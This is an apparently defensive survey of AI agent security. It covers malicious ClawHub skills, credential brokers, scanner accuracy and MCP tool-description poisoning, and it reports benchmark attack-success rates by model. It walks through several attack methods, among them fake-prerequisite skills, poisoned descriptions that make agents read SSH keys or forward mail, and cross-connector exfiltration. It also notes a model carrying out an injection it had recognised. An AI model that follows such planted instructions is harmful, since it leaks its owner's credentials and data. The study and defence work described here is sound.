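A sandbox protects the computer an agent runs on, but the agent's stored tokens often give it access to accounts hosted elsewhere. Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* (2026) examined 1,937 community skills and found that 336 requested access to Google Workspace, Google's email and office software, and more than 127 requested private keys or passwords. Once an owner grants a token, the agent reuses it without asking about each action. An instruction planted in an email can then make the agent search the mailbox or set up a forwarding rule, using only valid logins and ordinary requests.

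Hacktron's *Hacking OpenAI* describes how the security company's researchers took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026, using flaws in OpenAI's help forum software and login system. One employee had connected Codex to OpenAI's internal code, so the researchers used it to propose a harmless change there and did not need to break Codex's sandbox. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report.

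The simplest remedy is to remove credentials before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it sets up the environment, then deletes them. This works for a password needed only to install software, but not for one the agent needs all day to check email.

With a secret reference, the settings file holds a pointer to a key stored elsewhere, and the harness looks up the key when it needs it. OpenClaw can do this for the SSH keys that connect it to a remote sandbox. It writes the key to a temporary file with restricted access and deletes the file when the session ends. This keeps the key out of settings files, which people copy and share, but the program that uses the key still receives the real one.

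### Credential brokers

A credential broker keeps API keys away from the agent. Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, places each agent in a small virtual machine and runs a proxy on the host, according to PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk*. The agent sends a request without the real key and the proxy adds it on the way out, so an intruder who controls the whole virtual machine still finds no key there to copy.

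The broker must also send each key only to the right server. Docker Sandboxes did not ensure this in versions 0.43.0 up to 0.55.0, according to SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026). When a developer approved a kit, a package that configures an agent, Docker recorded the addresses allowed to receive the key but did not check them again on later runs. A malicious update to the kit could name a different server, and the proxy would send the key there without the developer's approval. The logs did not show that the proxy had added a key. The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub.

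This was much like the OpenShell race, except that weeks could pass between the check and the use. The virtual machine worked as intended throughout. Docker released a fix on 30 November that enforces the approved addresses. PCQuest found no confirmation of widespread attacks.

### What the agent can still reach

A credential broker keeps keys outside the sandbox and uses them to log in on behalf of programs inside it. Docker Sandboxes handles the developer's SSH keys this way, so that the agent can send code to a repository. @IT's *人が「承認」した無害なコマンドでAIが乗っ取られる コードエディタCursorを襲った“2行の攻撃”* explains that an intruder inside the sandbox cannot copy the keys but can use them while the sandbox is running. Rules about which addresses the sandbox may contact limit where the intruder can use them.

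Shared folders give the agent another way to affect the host. By default, the agent works in the developer's live project folder, where it can change build files and the scripts that Git runs automatically. When the developer later builds the project or uses Git outside the sandbox, the altered script runs on the host with the developer's full permissions. Git's usual list of changes does not show edits to its own scripts, so even a careful developer could miss them. Docker has an option to give the agent a separate copy of the project instead.

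The hardest case to prevent is misuse of a service that the agent is supposed to use. Suppose an owner lets an agent read and send email, and a planted instruction makes it forward a contract to an intruder. Neither the sandbox nor the credential broker stops this, because the command stays inside the sandbox and the broker adds a valid token to a request bound for the mail service the owner approved. A read-only token would prevent the theft, but the agent could no longer answer email.

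## Skills: instructions and code installed from strangers

Owners install skills so that their agents will follow them. A skill's author therefore doesn't have to overcome any training that teaches the model to ignore orders in incoming text, as someone hiding an instruction in an email does.

### Inside the folder

Anthropic introduced the skill format in October 2025, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Several dozen products now accept it, including Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. A skill is a folder whose only required file is SKILL.md. The file's header gives the skill's name and describes what it does and when to use it. The rest of the file tells the agent, in ordinary prose, how to do the task. A skill for PDF files, for example, might tell the agent to run a script from the same folder whenever the owner wants the text of a document. The folder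 can also hold templates, data files and further instructions.

Authors usually publish their skills on a marketplace, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub. An owner installs a skill with a single command, which copies the skill's folder to their machine. The agent can then follow the skill's instructions and run its scripts whenever a task seems to call for them.

Li and colleagues point out that the owner approves a skill only once, at installation, and often based only on its description. The format ties approval to the skill rather than to a particular version, so if the author later changes the instructions, the new text needs no new approval. Removing a skill from the marketplace does not affect the copies people have already installed.

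### When the model reads it

In the standard design, the harness first loads only the names and descriptions of installed skills into the context window. If the model judges that a description fits the owner's request, it reads the full SKILL.md and then any other files the instructions mention. When the agent runs a script, only the output enters the context window, so the model may never see the code.

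OpenClaw works this way, according to its *Skills* documentation. In April, Suwansathit and colleagues described it as loading whole skill files when a session starts, but the current documentation is the better guide to what it does now. Some smaller harnesses do load everything. One package, documented in pkg.go.dev's *skills* (2026), adds the skills' content to the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every request.

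When a harness loads every skill's instructions at the start, one malicious skill can influence every conversation, even those unrelated to its advertised task. Reading skills on demand keeps a malicious skill's instructions away from the model until it picks that skill. This gives limited protection against a determined attacker, because the model picks skills by their descriptions, and the attacker can write one that claims to suit almost any request. Attackers can exploit tool descriptions in protocol connectors in a similar way. OpenClaw owners can reduce the exposure further by giving each agent its own short list of permitted skills.

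### Harm without malicious code

Programmers have installed packages of strangers' code for decades, and attackers have hidden malware in them for nearly as long. Unlike a malicious package, a malicious skill can consist entirely of prose, because the agent already has the tools to do the damage. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill that summarises spreadsheet files. Its last step tells the agent to upload the file to an outside address for "validation". A virus scanner would find only a text file of instructions.

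Malicious packages usually run when someone installs or loads them, whereas a malicious skill acts during a task the owner asked for. *MalSkillBench* (2026), a collection of malicious skills for testing scanners, describes how this lets an attacker disguise theft as part of the task. For example, the attacker can label reading the owner's credentials "authentication setup" and collecting their files "context synchronization".

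Agents often follow harmful instructions planted in skills. Skill-Inject, a benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, measures how coding agents respond to such skills. *SkillGate* (2026) summarises the result by saying that agents were broadly susceptible across types of attack, though Li and colleagues note that models differ in how they respond to the same malicious skill. Training a model to ignore commands in tool output is of limited use here, because skills work by giving the model commands. The model has to judge whether each step serves the task, and a harmful step can sound as if it does, such as uploading a file for validation.

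### The fake Yahoo Finance skill

Suwansathit and colleagues analyzed a ClawHub skill called yahoofinance, which was presented as a tool for looking up stock data but contained nothing that could look up a share price. Its SKILL.md opened with a notice that the skill needed a helper program, whose name made it sound like part of OpenClaw. The notice instructed Windows users to download an archive, open it with a password and run the program inside, and Mac users to copy a command from a public text-sharing page and run it in Terminal.

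Suppose an owner with this skill asks their agent about a stock. The agent reads SKILL.md, reports that a required program is missing, and passes on the instructions for installing it. The owner has no particular reason to be suspicious, because the request comes from their own assistant and looks like the setup notes that come with much genuine software. They follow the instructions, and the intruder's program runs on their computer.

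The intruder also designed the attack to get past scanners. The skill's folder contained no program. The contents of the Windows archive appeared to be encrypted, and the program that loaded them was hosted at a separate address. The Mac command displayed a plausible web address, while a disguised part of the command fetched a script from somewhere else.

An allowlist or a sandbox would not have stopped this, because the owner ran the program outside the harness. An agent in unattended mode might have run the installation commands itself, and a sandbox would then have limited what those commands could reach.

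### ClawHavoc

Fake prerequisites of this kind were the main trick in ClawHavoc, a campaign that put hundreds of malicious skills on ClawHub in late January and early February 2026. According to *ASTELD* (2026), anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish there. The main campaign installed Atomic Stealer, malware that collects browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and system data.

The security company Koi Security audited the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and identified 341 of them (12%) as malicious. All but six belonged to this one campaign, according to *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026). By mid-February the number of malicious skills had risen to 824, but their share had fallen to about 8% because the marketplace had grown past 10,700 skills.

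Many accounts of ClawHavoc use a larger number, 1,184, which *SkillGate* equates to roughly 20% of listed skills. Bhardwaj attributes the 1,184 to the security group Antiy CERT, which counted packages in the marketplace's historical repository. That count can include skills that ClawHub had already removed, so dividing it by the number listed on a given day gives a doubtful percentage.

All of these totals also overstate the number of separate attacks. Of the 703 malicious ClawHub skills in *MalSkillBench*, 607 used a fake prerequisite, and two accounts had published 569 of them. When Yang and colleagues removed duplicates from the same collection, 193 skills were left. Publishing one lure under a hundred names takes an intruder almost no effort and makes it more likely that someone searching the marketplace will find it.

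Li and colleagues report a later campaign that ran throughout July 2026 and reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. It collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and other login tokens from programmers' computers and automated build machines. Publishers can inflate installation counts, and one machine can install a skill many times, so the number of victims was probably much lower.

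### How many skills are dangerous

Audits of public skills have produced shares ranging from 0.2% to 38%. Much of the spread comes from what each audit counted.

*ClawdPwned*, presented at a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, judged ClawHub skills against the OWASP LLM Top 10, a standard list of security risks in language-model software. Liu and colleagues ran two surveys of several marketplaces, one for vulnerabilities and one for malicious behaviour. Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, published the verdicts of ClawHub's own automated review as they stood on 31 May. The group works at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, which supplies one of ClawHub's scanners.

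| Audit | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 | Skills that are likely malicious | 49 (1.9%) |
| Liu and colleagues, first survey | 31,132 | Skills with at least one vulnerability | 26.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, second survey | 98,380 | Skills with confirmed malicious behaviour | 157 (0.16%) |
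| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Skills that ClawHub's review rated malicious | 206 (0.3%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | Skills that ClawHub's review rated suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) |

Sources disagree about how many skills the 26.1% figure is based on. Li and colleagues and Bhardwaj give 42,447, while Yang and colleagues, Koc and colleagues, and Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026), in *Scanning the Harness*, give 31,132. The smaller number is safer to use because Yang and colleagues specify that it refers to skills analysed, while the larger one probably counts everything Liu and colleagues collected. Bhardwaj also reports that when the survey's scanner flagged a skill, it was right only 86.7% of the time.

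The 26.1% refers to vulnerable skills and Koi's 12% to malicious ones, so comparing the two figures doesn't show which kind is more common. The author of a malicious skill means harm, while a vulnerable skill can be honest work with a weakness that somebody else might exploit, such as an instruction to act on comments other people leave on a piece of code. Malicious skills need to be removed and vulnerable ones repaired. Neither group is a subset of the other, since a well-written skill that steals passwords may have no vulnerability.

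ClawHub's "suspicious" rating means that someone should review the skill before trusting it, perhaps because its permissions are too broad or its description leaves something out. A known OpenClaw maintainer published one of the 25,504 suspicious skills, which controls Roku television devices. The skill is genuine, but it accepts commands through Telegram without clear access control, and its description does not properly disclose this.

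Even audits that looked for the same thing disagree. Koi and *ClawdPwned* examined marketplaces of similar size, but Koi found seven times as many malicious skills. Different criteria could explain part of the gap, and so could timing, since ClawHavoc's skills appeared and disappeared within weeks. *ClawdPwned* also reports that 92.4% of its 49 malicious skills disclose sensitive information, but no whole number out of 49 gives that percentage.

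Careful checking also leaves some cases unresolved. Yang and colleagues reviewed the 157 skills from Liu and colleagues' second survey by hand and agreed that 95 were malicious. They judged 34 benign and the other 28 either risky or impossible to classify.

The 0.3% is probably the most relevant of these figures for an owner choosing a skill on ClawHub, because it is fairly recent and covers nearly the whole marketplace. But it leaves out whatever the automated reviewer it depends on missed.

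### What scanning catches

In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check every skill on ClawHub. According to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026), ClawHub computes a fingerprint of each skill and looks for it in VirusTotal's database. If there is no match, ClawHub uploads the whole folder, and a tool called Code Insight analyses it. ClawHub then automatically approves benign skills, puts a warning on suspicious ones, and blocks downloads of those it considers malicious.

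VirusTotal's *Code Insight + OpenClaw skill packages* (2026) reports that the company had analysed more than 3,016 OpenClaw skills by 9 February and found some that stole data, contained backdoors or directly installed malware. The scanning removed a lot of crude malware.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found five malicious skills that ClawHub had not blocked between February and May. Two were disguised as assistants for the trading site TradingView and used the same fake prerequisite as ClawHavoc, three months after that campaign made it well known. ClawHub's automated audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.

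A third skill, omnicogg, hid its malicious command at the top of a file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding. Many scanners skip very large files to save time, and VirusTotal returned a clean verdict. JFrog's *Anatomy of a Deception*, which first exposed the skill in March, counted more than 5,000 downloads in its first 19 days.

The remaining two contained no conventional malware. One, money-radar, gave financial advice, but its instructions made the agent fetch a list of about 60 products from the publisher's server each time and recommend them through links that paid the publisher. The publisher could change the list at any time without changing the installed skill. The other had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency in the publisher's wallet to push up the price of a token the publisher had already bought.

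OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The five cases show that the scanners could miss a well-known lure in plain text, but they can't show how much the scanners miss overall. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, also sells products against this threat. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes more than 40 other malicious skills, from two accounts, that got past VirusTotal because the malware itself was hosted on convincing fake websites.

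### Why scanners disagree

ClawHub now combines VirusTotal with two other scanners. One matches suspicious patterns in code and text, and the other, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, uses a language model to assess what a skill's instructions would have an agent do. Another model produces the final verdict from the scanners' findings and details about the publisher.

The scanners rarely flag the same skills. Koc and colleagues found that 35,600 of the 67,453 skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 468 by all three. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally rated malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. Low overlap is expected, because VirusTotal mainly checks files for malware, while SkillSpector checks for instructions that give an agent too much power. The final reviewer identified 50 of the 206 that no scanner had flagged, using other evidence such as the skill's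 origin.

Those verdicts are automated, so they can't show which scanner is right. Yang and colleagues ran a fairer test, with 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills from seven collections. Some came from real marketplaces, and researchers built the others.

| Detector | Malicious skills missed | Harmless skills wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own pattern-matching rules | 92.6% | 0% |
| Cisco's skill-scanner, rules only | 63.9% | 12.0% |
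| Cisco's skill-scanner with a language model (Qwen3.6) | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| skill-vetter with the same model | 7.0% | 6.3% |

The first row covers only ClawHub's rules, which are one part of its review, and the full review does much better. The rules do badly mostly because they match known patterns, while prose can express the same request in many ways. Adding a language model helps a great deal. The best performer overall is skill-vetter, which ClawHub doesn't use. It is itself a skill, and it guides a coding agent through a review.

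In most of their misses, the detectors that use language models had identified the harmful content but decided not to block it. In 92 of skill-vetter's 177 misses across three models, it found malicious instructions but dismissed them because the folder contained no executable code, even though instructions can do harm without it. Yang and colleagues rewrote skill-vetter's instructions to correct such errors. On one test set with GPT-5.4, its average misses fell from about 11 to 6 out of 150, and its false alarms from 66 to 9.

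Some detectors were also inconsistent. When Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard scanned the same real-world skills three times, its verdict changed on 64% of them. An attacker whose skill fails such a scan could try resubmitting it.

### False alarms

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. If three in every thousand skills are malicious, which is roughly ClawHub's figure, skill-vetter at the rates above would catch nearly all three and wrongly flag about 63 harmless ones. If a marketplace blocked every flagged skill, it would lose many useful ones. If it only displayed warnings, users would learn to ignore them. This is a real risk on ClawHub, where SkillSpector's results in effect advised against installing 45.8% of the skills Yang and colleagues collected.

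False alarms already take up much of the maintainers' time. In about a month of spring 2026, OpenClaw closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub. Around 460 of them, roughly two-thirds, were appeals from authors whose skills the automated check had wrongly marked as suspicious. These figures don't give the check's error rate, because people whose skills were correctly flagged have little reason to appeal, and many whose skills were wrongly flagged may not bother.

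The most common cause of false alarms in Yang and colleagues' test was access to credentials or local files, which accounted for 36% of the findings they examined. One blocked skill, which made phone calls on the owner's behalf, had sent an API key to the phone service that issued it, which is how logging in works. To distinguish this from theft, a scanner has to identify which service the key belongs to and determine whether the skill has a legitimate reason to contact that service.

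### Signing and lockfiles

A digital signature lets anyone check who published a file and whether it has changed since. Suwansathit and colleagues found that OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature or a list of file fingerprints, and Koc and colleagues describe signing on ClawHub as proposed but not yet implemented. Signing would help protect an honest author's skill from tampering on its way to the owner, but it would have done little against ClawHavoc, whose publishers could have signed their own malware, unless ClawHub also verified who they were.

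A lockfile records the exact version of each installed component. If it also includes a fingerprint of the contents, the harness can refuse a component whose contents have changed since the owner approved it. OpenClaw records the version and source of each skill from ClawHub and has a command to verify them. Its newer library for shared servers goes further and fingerprints every file, including helper scripts. A conversation keeps the revision it started with until someone explicitly refreshes it.

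Neither measure covers text that a skill fetches as it runs. The publisher of money-radar could have changed the skill's advice every day while its files stayed identical and their signature stayed valid. Unit 42 recommends watching for connections that a skill's documentation doesn't mention. That is a better check in this case, but few individual owners are likely to do it.

OpenClaw also lets an owner choose a program to run before any skill is installed or updated. If that program doesn't return a valid response, the installation stops. A company could use this to permit only skills that its own staff have read. Reading a skill is more practical than reading most software because the important part is often a page or two of prose. A suspicious reader of the Yahoo Finance skill would have wondered why a stock lookup needed a password-protected archive.

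### Declared permissions

The skill format has an optional `allowed-tools` field that resembles a phone app's permissions for the camera or microphone. A phone enforces those permissions, but the skill specification doesn't require a harness to enforce `allowed-tools`. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Code reads the field but the company's toolkit for building agents ignores it, so the same skill can have different powers in the two products.

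Kapner and colleagues explain that, in Claude Code, the field approves the listed tools in advance, so the agent can use them without asking until the user's next message. It doesn't restrict the skill to those tools, although its name suggests that it does. The user's own rules for refusing or asking still apply, but a stranger's skill can use the field to remove prompts that would otherwise have appeared. Kapner and colleagues examined 2,660 public agent set-ups on GitHub and found that 101 contained a skill with broad approvals of this kind. They looked only at what the files declared, and many developers may have included the approvals for convenience.

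According to OpenClaw's documentation, the lists of permitted skills control which skills an agent sees but don't limit what the agent can do in a shell.

### Formal checks

Bhardwaj proposes a stricter tool, SkillFortify, which is meant to prove that a skill cannot use more access than it declares, whereas ordinary scanners look for signs of known attacks. For each kind of resource, SkillFortify estimates the greatest access the skill could obtain (none, read, write or admin) and compares it with the declaration. Where the access is uncertain, the tool deliberately overestimates it, so a skill whose estimate falls within its declaration cannot exceed that declaration, provided that the tool's model of skills is accurate.

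On a test set of 270 malicious and 270 harmless skills, SkillFortify raised no false alarms and scored 96.15% on F1, a measure that combines missed attacks with false alarms. Those figures imply that it caught 250 of the malicious skills. SkillFortify uses formal methods, but Bhardwaj reports that tracking the flow of information through the skills caught nothing that simple pattern matching had not already caught. Bhardwaj also assembled the test set, and tools often score lower on tests their developers did not build. In Yang and colleagues' study, detectors tended to do worse on skills from real marketplaces than on ones researchers had constructed.

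The proof also depends on the declaration being a useful limit. Li and colleagues note that a skill's description is too vague for a program to check the skill against it. A program could check a precise list of permissions, but such a list would have the same weakness as the allowlist rule for git. A skill that prepares tax returns could send the records to its author without exceeding its permissions.

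## Protocol connectors: what the Model Context Protocol lets in

A protocol connector gives an agent new tools, usually for an outside service such as a calendar, a database or a code repository, whereas a skill works with the tools the agent already has. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main standard for connectors, in late 2024. The announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits. Automated builds probably account for many of those downloads, but MCP is clearly in wide use.

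### How a harness talks to a connector

MCP has three roles. The host is the application the owner uses, here the harness. The specification calls the connector a server, even if it is a small program on the owner's laptop. For each server, the host creates a client, a piece of code that communicates only with that server.

A local connector is a program that the harness starts on the owner's machine. The two exchange messages through the program's standard input and output (stdio). A remote connector runs on somebody else's computer and receives requests over HTTP, as a website does.

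Earlier versions of MCP opened each connection with a handshake and kept a session open. The 28 July 2026 version dropped both, so each request now includes everything the connector needs to interpret it. A client can first check what a connector supports, or list its tools immediately. The example below, in which an agent looks up the weather, comes from the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

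| Step | Content | Outside text that enters the context window | Authority that leaves the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client requests the tool list | No details needed | None | A login token, if the connector requires one |
| Connector returns the list | One tool, `get_weather`, which takes a city or postcode | The tool's name, its description and the notes on its parameters | None |
| Client calls the tool | `get_weather` for New York | None | The arguments, and the token again |
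| Connector returns the result | 72°F, partly cloudy | The whole result, including any error message | None |

Whoever runs the connector supplies everything in the third column. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) points out that a description can be any length and that the format has no way to separate an explanation of the tool from an instruction to the model. Results can also include images, links and whole files.

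Connectors can attach annotations to their tools, such as a read-only label. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a connector the client trusts. Otherwise an intruder could label a dangerous tool read-only and avoid an approval prompt.

According to the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a connector should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other connectors. The host keeps the history and passes on only what each connector needs. But the model writes the arguments for each tool call, and it can put anything from its context window into them. An attacker who supplies a connector can therefore write a tool description that asks the model to include the conversation the host withholds.

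### Logging in

Authorisation is optional in MCP. Local connectors take their credentials from environment variables or similar settings. Remote ones should follow OAuth 2.1, a standard for issuing login tokens. In that process, the client's first request fails, and the connector's reply directs it to a login service. The client opens that service in the owner's browser, the owner approves access, and the service returns a one-time code. The client exchanges the code for an access token, which it attaches to every later request.

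Each token is valid for one connector. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires connectors to reject tokens that weren't issued for them and forbids them to pass tokens on. If connectors accepted each other's tokens, a dishonest operator of one connector could use the tokens it received to log in to another. The July version also requires the client to check which login service returned a code before redeeming it, if the service identifies itself.

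These rules make tokens harder to steal or misuse elsewhere, but they don't control what the model does with a valid one. Many connectors don't require a token. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote connectors in which about 41% had no authentication. Some of those may offer only public information, such as the weather, and have little need for authentication.

### Poisoned tool descriptions

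In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs showed that hidden instructions in a tool's description could make Claude Desktop and Cursor send out private data. The model reads every description when it plans a task, so it can follow the instructions without calling that tool.

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) report in *MCPTox* that such a description is effective when it specifies when to act, what to do and a plausible reason for doing it. One of their examples is a fake security tool whose description presents reading the owner's SSH key as a routine check before any file operation. When the owner asks for a new file, the agent uses a legitimate tool to read the key. Restricting the fake tool would not help, because it never runs. When Wang and colleagues moved attacks designed for tool results into descriptions, almost none worked, because they didn't specify when to act.

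A harness can scan tool descriptions before the model reads them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner that looks for instruction-like wording, encoded text and unusual length. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, mostly because they recommended another tool by name. It missed attacks in other languages, attacks phrased as company policy and attacks that arrived in tool results. *Labels Are Not Endpoints* (2026) mentions an attack, ShareLock, that spreads its instructions over several descriptions, which would make it harder to detect with a scanner that reads them one at a time.

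*Weighing the Envelope* (2026) describes a different remedy, TRUSTDESC, which ignores the tool author's description and generates a new one from the tool's code. This is a good idea for local connectors, but the owner of a harness seldom has the code for remote connectors.

### Descriptions that change after approval

A connector may change its tool list at any time. An owner could approve a harmless weather tool on Monday and receive a poisoned description from the same connector on Tuesday. Invariant Labs called this a rug pull. Connectors should notify subscribed clients of changes, but an intruder who runs the connector can withhold the notification.

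Shaikh and Montaruli reported the problem to the maintainers of MCP's software kit, who rejected the report. The maintainers held that the host should protect the owner by reviewing tool calls.

Shaikh and Montaruli propose that the harness store a fingerprint of each tool description when it first receives it and raise an alert if the description later changes. None of the agent-building libraries they examined does this. The libraries request the tool list at most once per session, so a harness would have to keep the fingerprints between sessions to catch a change made in the meantime. Like a lockfile for skills, a fingerprint covers the text and not the behaviour behind it, so the operator of a remote connector could start copying the arguments sent to a tool without triggering an alert.

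### One connector steering another

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that Snyk Labs demonstrated in 2025. An agent has two connectors, one that fetches web pages and one that converts files to a simple text format. The owner asks for a summary of a page. Hidden text on the page makes the model use the second connector to read a private file, then use the first to send the contents to the attacker. Both connectors work as intended, so neither has a bug to patch.

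An intruder who runs a connector can manipulate an agent without using a web page. In some of Wang and colleagues' tests, the description of an unrelated tool made the agent change the recipient of an email it sent through a legitimate tool.

Tool names can also clash. MCP recommends unique names within one connector, but two connectors can each offer a tool called `search`, and the model may call the wrong one. The specification advises hosts to add a prefix that identifies the connector. Pydantic AI, one of the libraries that Shaikh and Montaruli tested, rejects duplicate names. This check stopped 14 of their 45 scenarios, although the library's developers hadn't meant it as a defence against poisoning.

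Prefixes would not have stopped the Snyk Labs attack. To stop it, the harness has to detect that one session combines private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out. A March post on the Model Context Protocol blog (2026) describes proposed labels that would let a client detect this combination. A malicious connector could carry false labels, but accurate labels would be enough where both connectors are genuine, as they were in this attack. Until such labels exist, an owner can avoid the problem by not giving one agent both connectors.

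### A connector that acts for the wrong person

Some connectors are proxies, which stand between many clients and a service such as a company's file store. The proxy may log in to the service under a single identity, whichever client it is working for. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains how an attacker can exploit this:

1. The owner logs in through the proxy and approves it. The service stores a cookie in the owner's browser to record the approval.
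2. The attacker registers a client of their own with the proxy, gives an address they control for receiving login codes, and sends the owner a link.
3. The owner clicks the link. The service finds the cookie and skips the approval page.
4. The login code goes to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then use the service as the owner.

The proxy is a confused deputy, a program with broad rights that uses them for someone who lacks them. The guidance cites no real incident, so there is little evidence of how often this happens. To prevent it, the proxy has to ask the owner to approve each client by name, show where the login code will go, and send the code only to the exact address the client registered.

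A simpler version of the mistake has become more relevant since MCP dropped sessions. A shopping basket connector, for example, now returns a basket identifier, which the model includes in later calls. If the connector accepts that identifier as proof of who is calling, anyone who guesses it can use the basket. An attacker may not need to guess, because the identifier is in the context window and an injected instruction could make the model reveal it. The guidance requires connectors that use authorisation to check the caller on every call.

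### Ordinary flaws in connector code

Zheng and colleagues cite three flaws from 2025 in Anthropic's own Git connector. One concerned file paths, another let a value act as an option to the `git` command, and the third allowed access outside the permitted repository. The second resembles the `sort` bypass in OpenClaw. The usual remedies are for the connector to check every path against the permitted folder and reject any value that `git` would interpret as an option.

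Prompt injection makes these flaws easier to exploit. An attacker normally needs a way to send input to a flawed program, but the model writes the input to a connector. An instruction planted in a bug report may therefore be enough to get a malicious value to a connector that accepts no outside connections.

A local connector that uses HTTP is also vulnerable to DNS rebinding. An attacker's website can change the address its domain name points to, so that the owner's browser sends the site's requests to the owner's own machine. The Model Context Protocol (2026) transport rules require connectors to check which site a request came from and refuse it if that site is not valid.

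### The files that declare connectors

To add a local connector, an owner puts its start command in a configuration file. The harness runs that command with the owner's permissions, unless it uses a sandbox. Teams often keep these files in shared repositories, so a stranger's repository can include a configuration file with a command the stranger chose. MCP's guidance requires any harness with one-click installation to show the owner the full command and get approval before running it.

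The security company OX Security called the stdio design a critical flaw at the core of MCP. According to Zheng and colleagues, MCP's maintainers treated the behaviour as intended, while products built on MCP still needed protection against specific attacks. The maintainers' position is reasonable because the file exists to start programs, but it assumes that the owner wrote the command or at least read it.

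A command that is harmless today may start different code next month. Kapner and colleagues found that 260 of the 1,063 public set-ups with MCP configuration (24.5%) named a connector's package without specifying an exact version. A new installation can fetch a release that nobody on the team has examined. The study covers what the files declare, and it doesn't show that any of these set-ups ran malicious code. Specifying an exact version is easy, but the package's dependencies can still change unless a lockfile covers them too.

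### How often poisoning works

Wang and colleagues built their 2025 benchmark from 45 real connectors with 353 tools. They added a poisoned tool to each connector's list, gave the model an ordinary request, and recorded which tools it tried to call. Across 1,348 test cases and 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, with a high of 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Models almost never refused outright, and the more capable ones were often easier to exploit because they followed instructions better.

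In July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli did a newer test in which the tools actually ran. They tried 45 attack scenarios on 18 models in 12 configurations (eleven agent-building libraries and OpenAI's API without one). Each agent had access to a legitimate connector, a malicious one and a folder with a planted secret. Overall, 22.9% of attacks succeeded, but the rate varied widely between models.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded |
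|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

The attacks counted as successful varied in how much harm they did. The planted secret demonstrably reached the attacker's server in only 12.1% of them. About half involved a call to a tool on the malicious connector itself, which recorded the call and sent nothing further. Counting these cases is reasonable because a real attacker would have received whatever the call contained, though not all of them exposed the secret.

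Anthropic's newer models resisted poisoning much better than its older ones, while Mistral's newer large model did worse than its predecessor, so the results don't support a general rule that capable models are easier to poison. Shaikh and Montaruli attribute the differences mainly to how much each company invests in safety training, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also didn't check how well the models completed the tasks without an attack, so some low attack success rates may reflect poor use of tools. Comparisons between the two benchmarks are especially doubtful because DeepSeek-R1's rate was above 60% in the first and 3.6% in the second.

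The strongest models in the July test resist published attacks well, but in 4 of its 10 failures, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the attack as prompt injection and then carried it out anyway. The scenarios were fixed and based on known techniques, which newer models may have had in their training data. Attacks that adapt to the model can still succeed, as Gray Swan's tests of the later Fable 5.1 showed. The July test included no Gemini model and nothing released since July.

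Instructions in Chinese or German that claimed to be a compliance requirement worked 66% of the time, while instructions in invisible characters never worked. Because the first group combined a foreign language with a claim of authority, it's unclear from this test which was responsible.

None of the libraries checked descriptions for poisoning. Nine of the 12 configurations had overall attack success rates between 23% and 26%. AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, but only because it seldom completed the outgoing calls that the model requested. This was an accident of its design, and Shaikh and Montaruli advise against treating AG2 as a safer choice. Smolagents, which presents tools to the model as program code, had the highest rate, 34.4%.

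### When protocols meet

Agents also use other protocols, for example to hand a task to another agent. Zheng and colleagues analysed five in June 2026 with a system called AgentThread. It extracts the rules from a protocol's specification and notes whether each is mandatory, recommended or missing. It then turns them into a formal model, and a program searches the model for a sequence of steps that breaks a security requirement. If real software can run that sequence, AgentThread replays it on that software.

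The researchers applied 11 checks to each of five protocols. Of the 55 combinations, 35 produced a finding, 10 passed, and 10 did not apply or went unchecked. A further 80 tests on software kits and working connectors confirmed 12 of the 35 findings. Many findings concern protections that a specification never required, so they are design gaps rather than violations.

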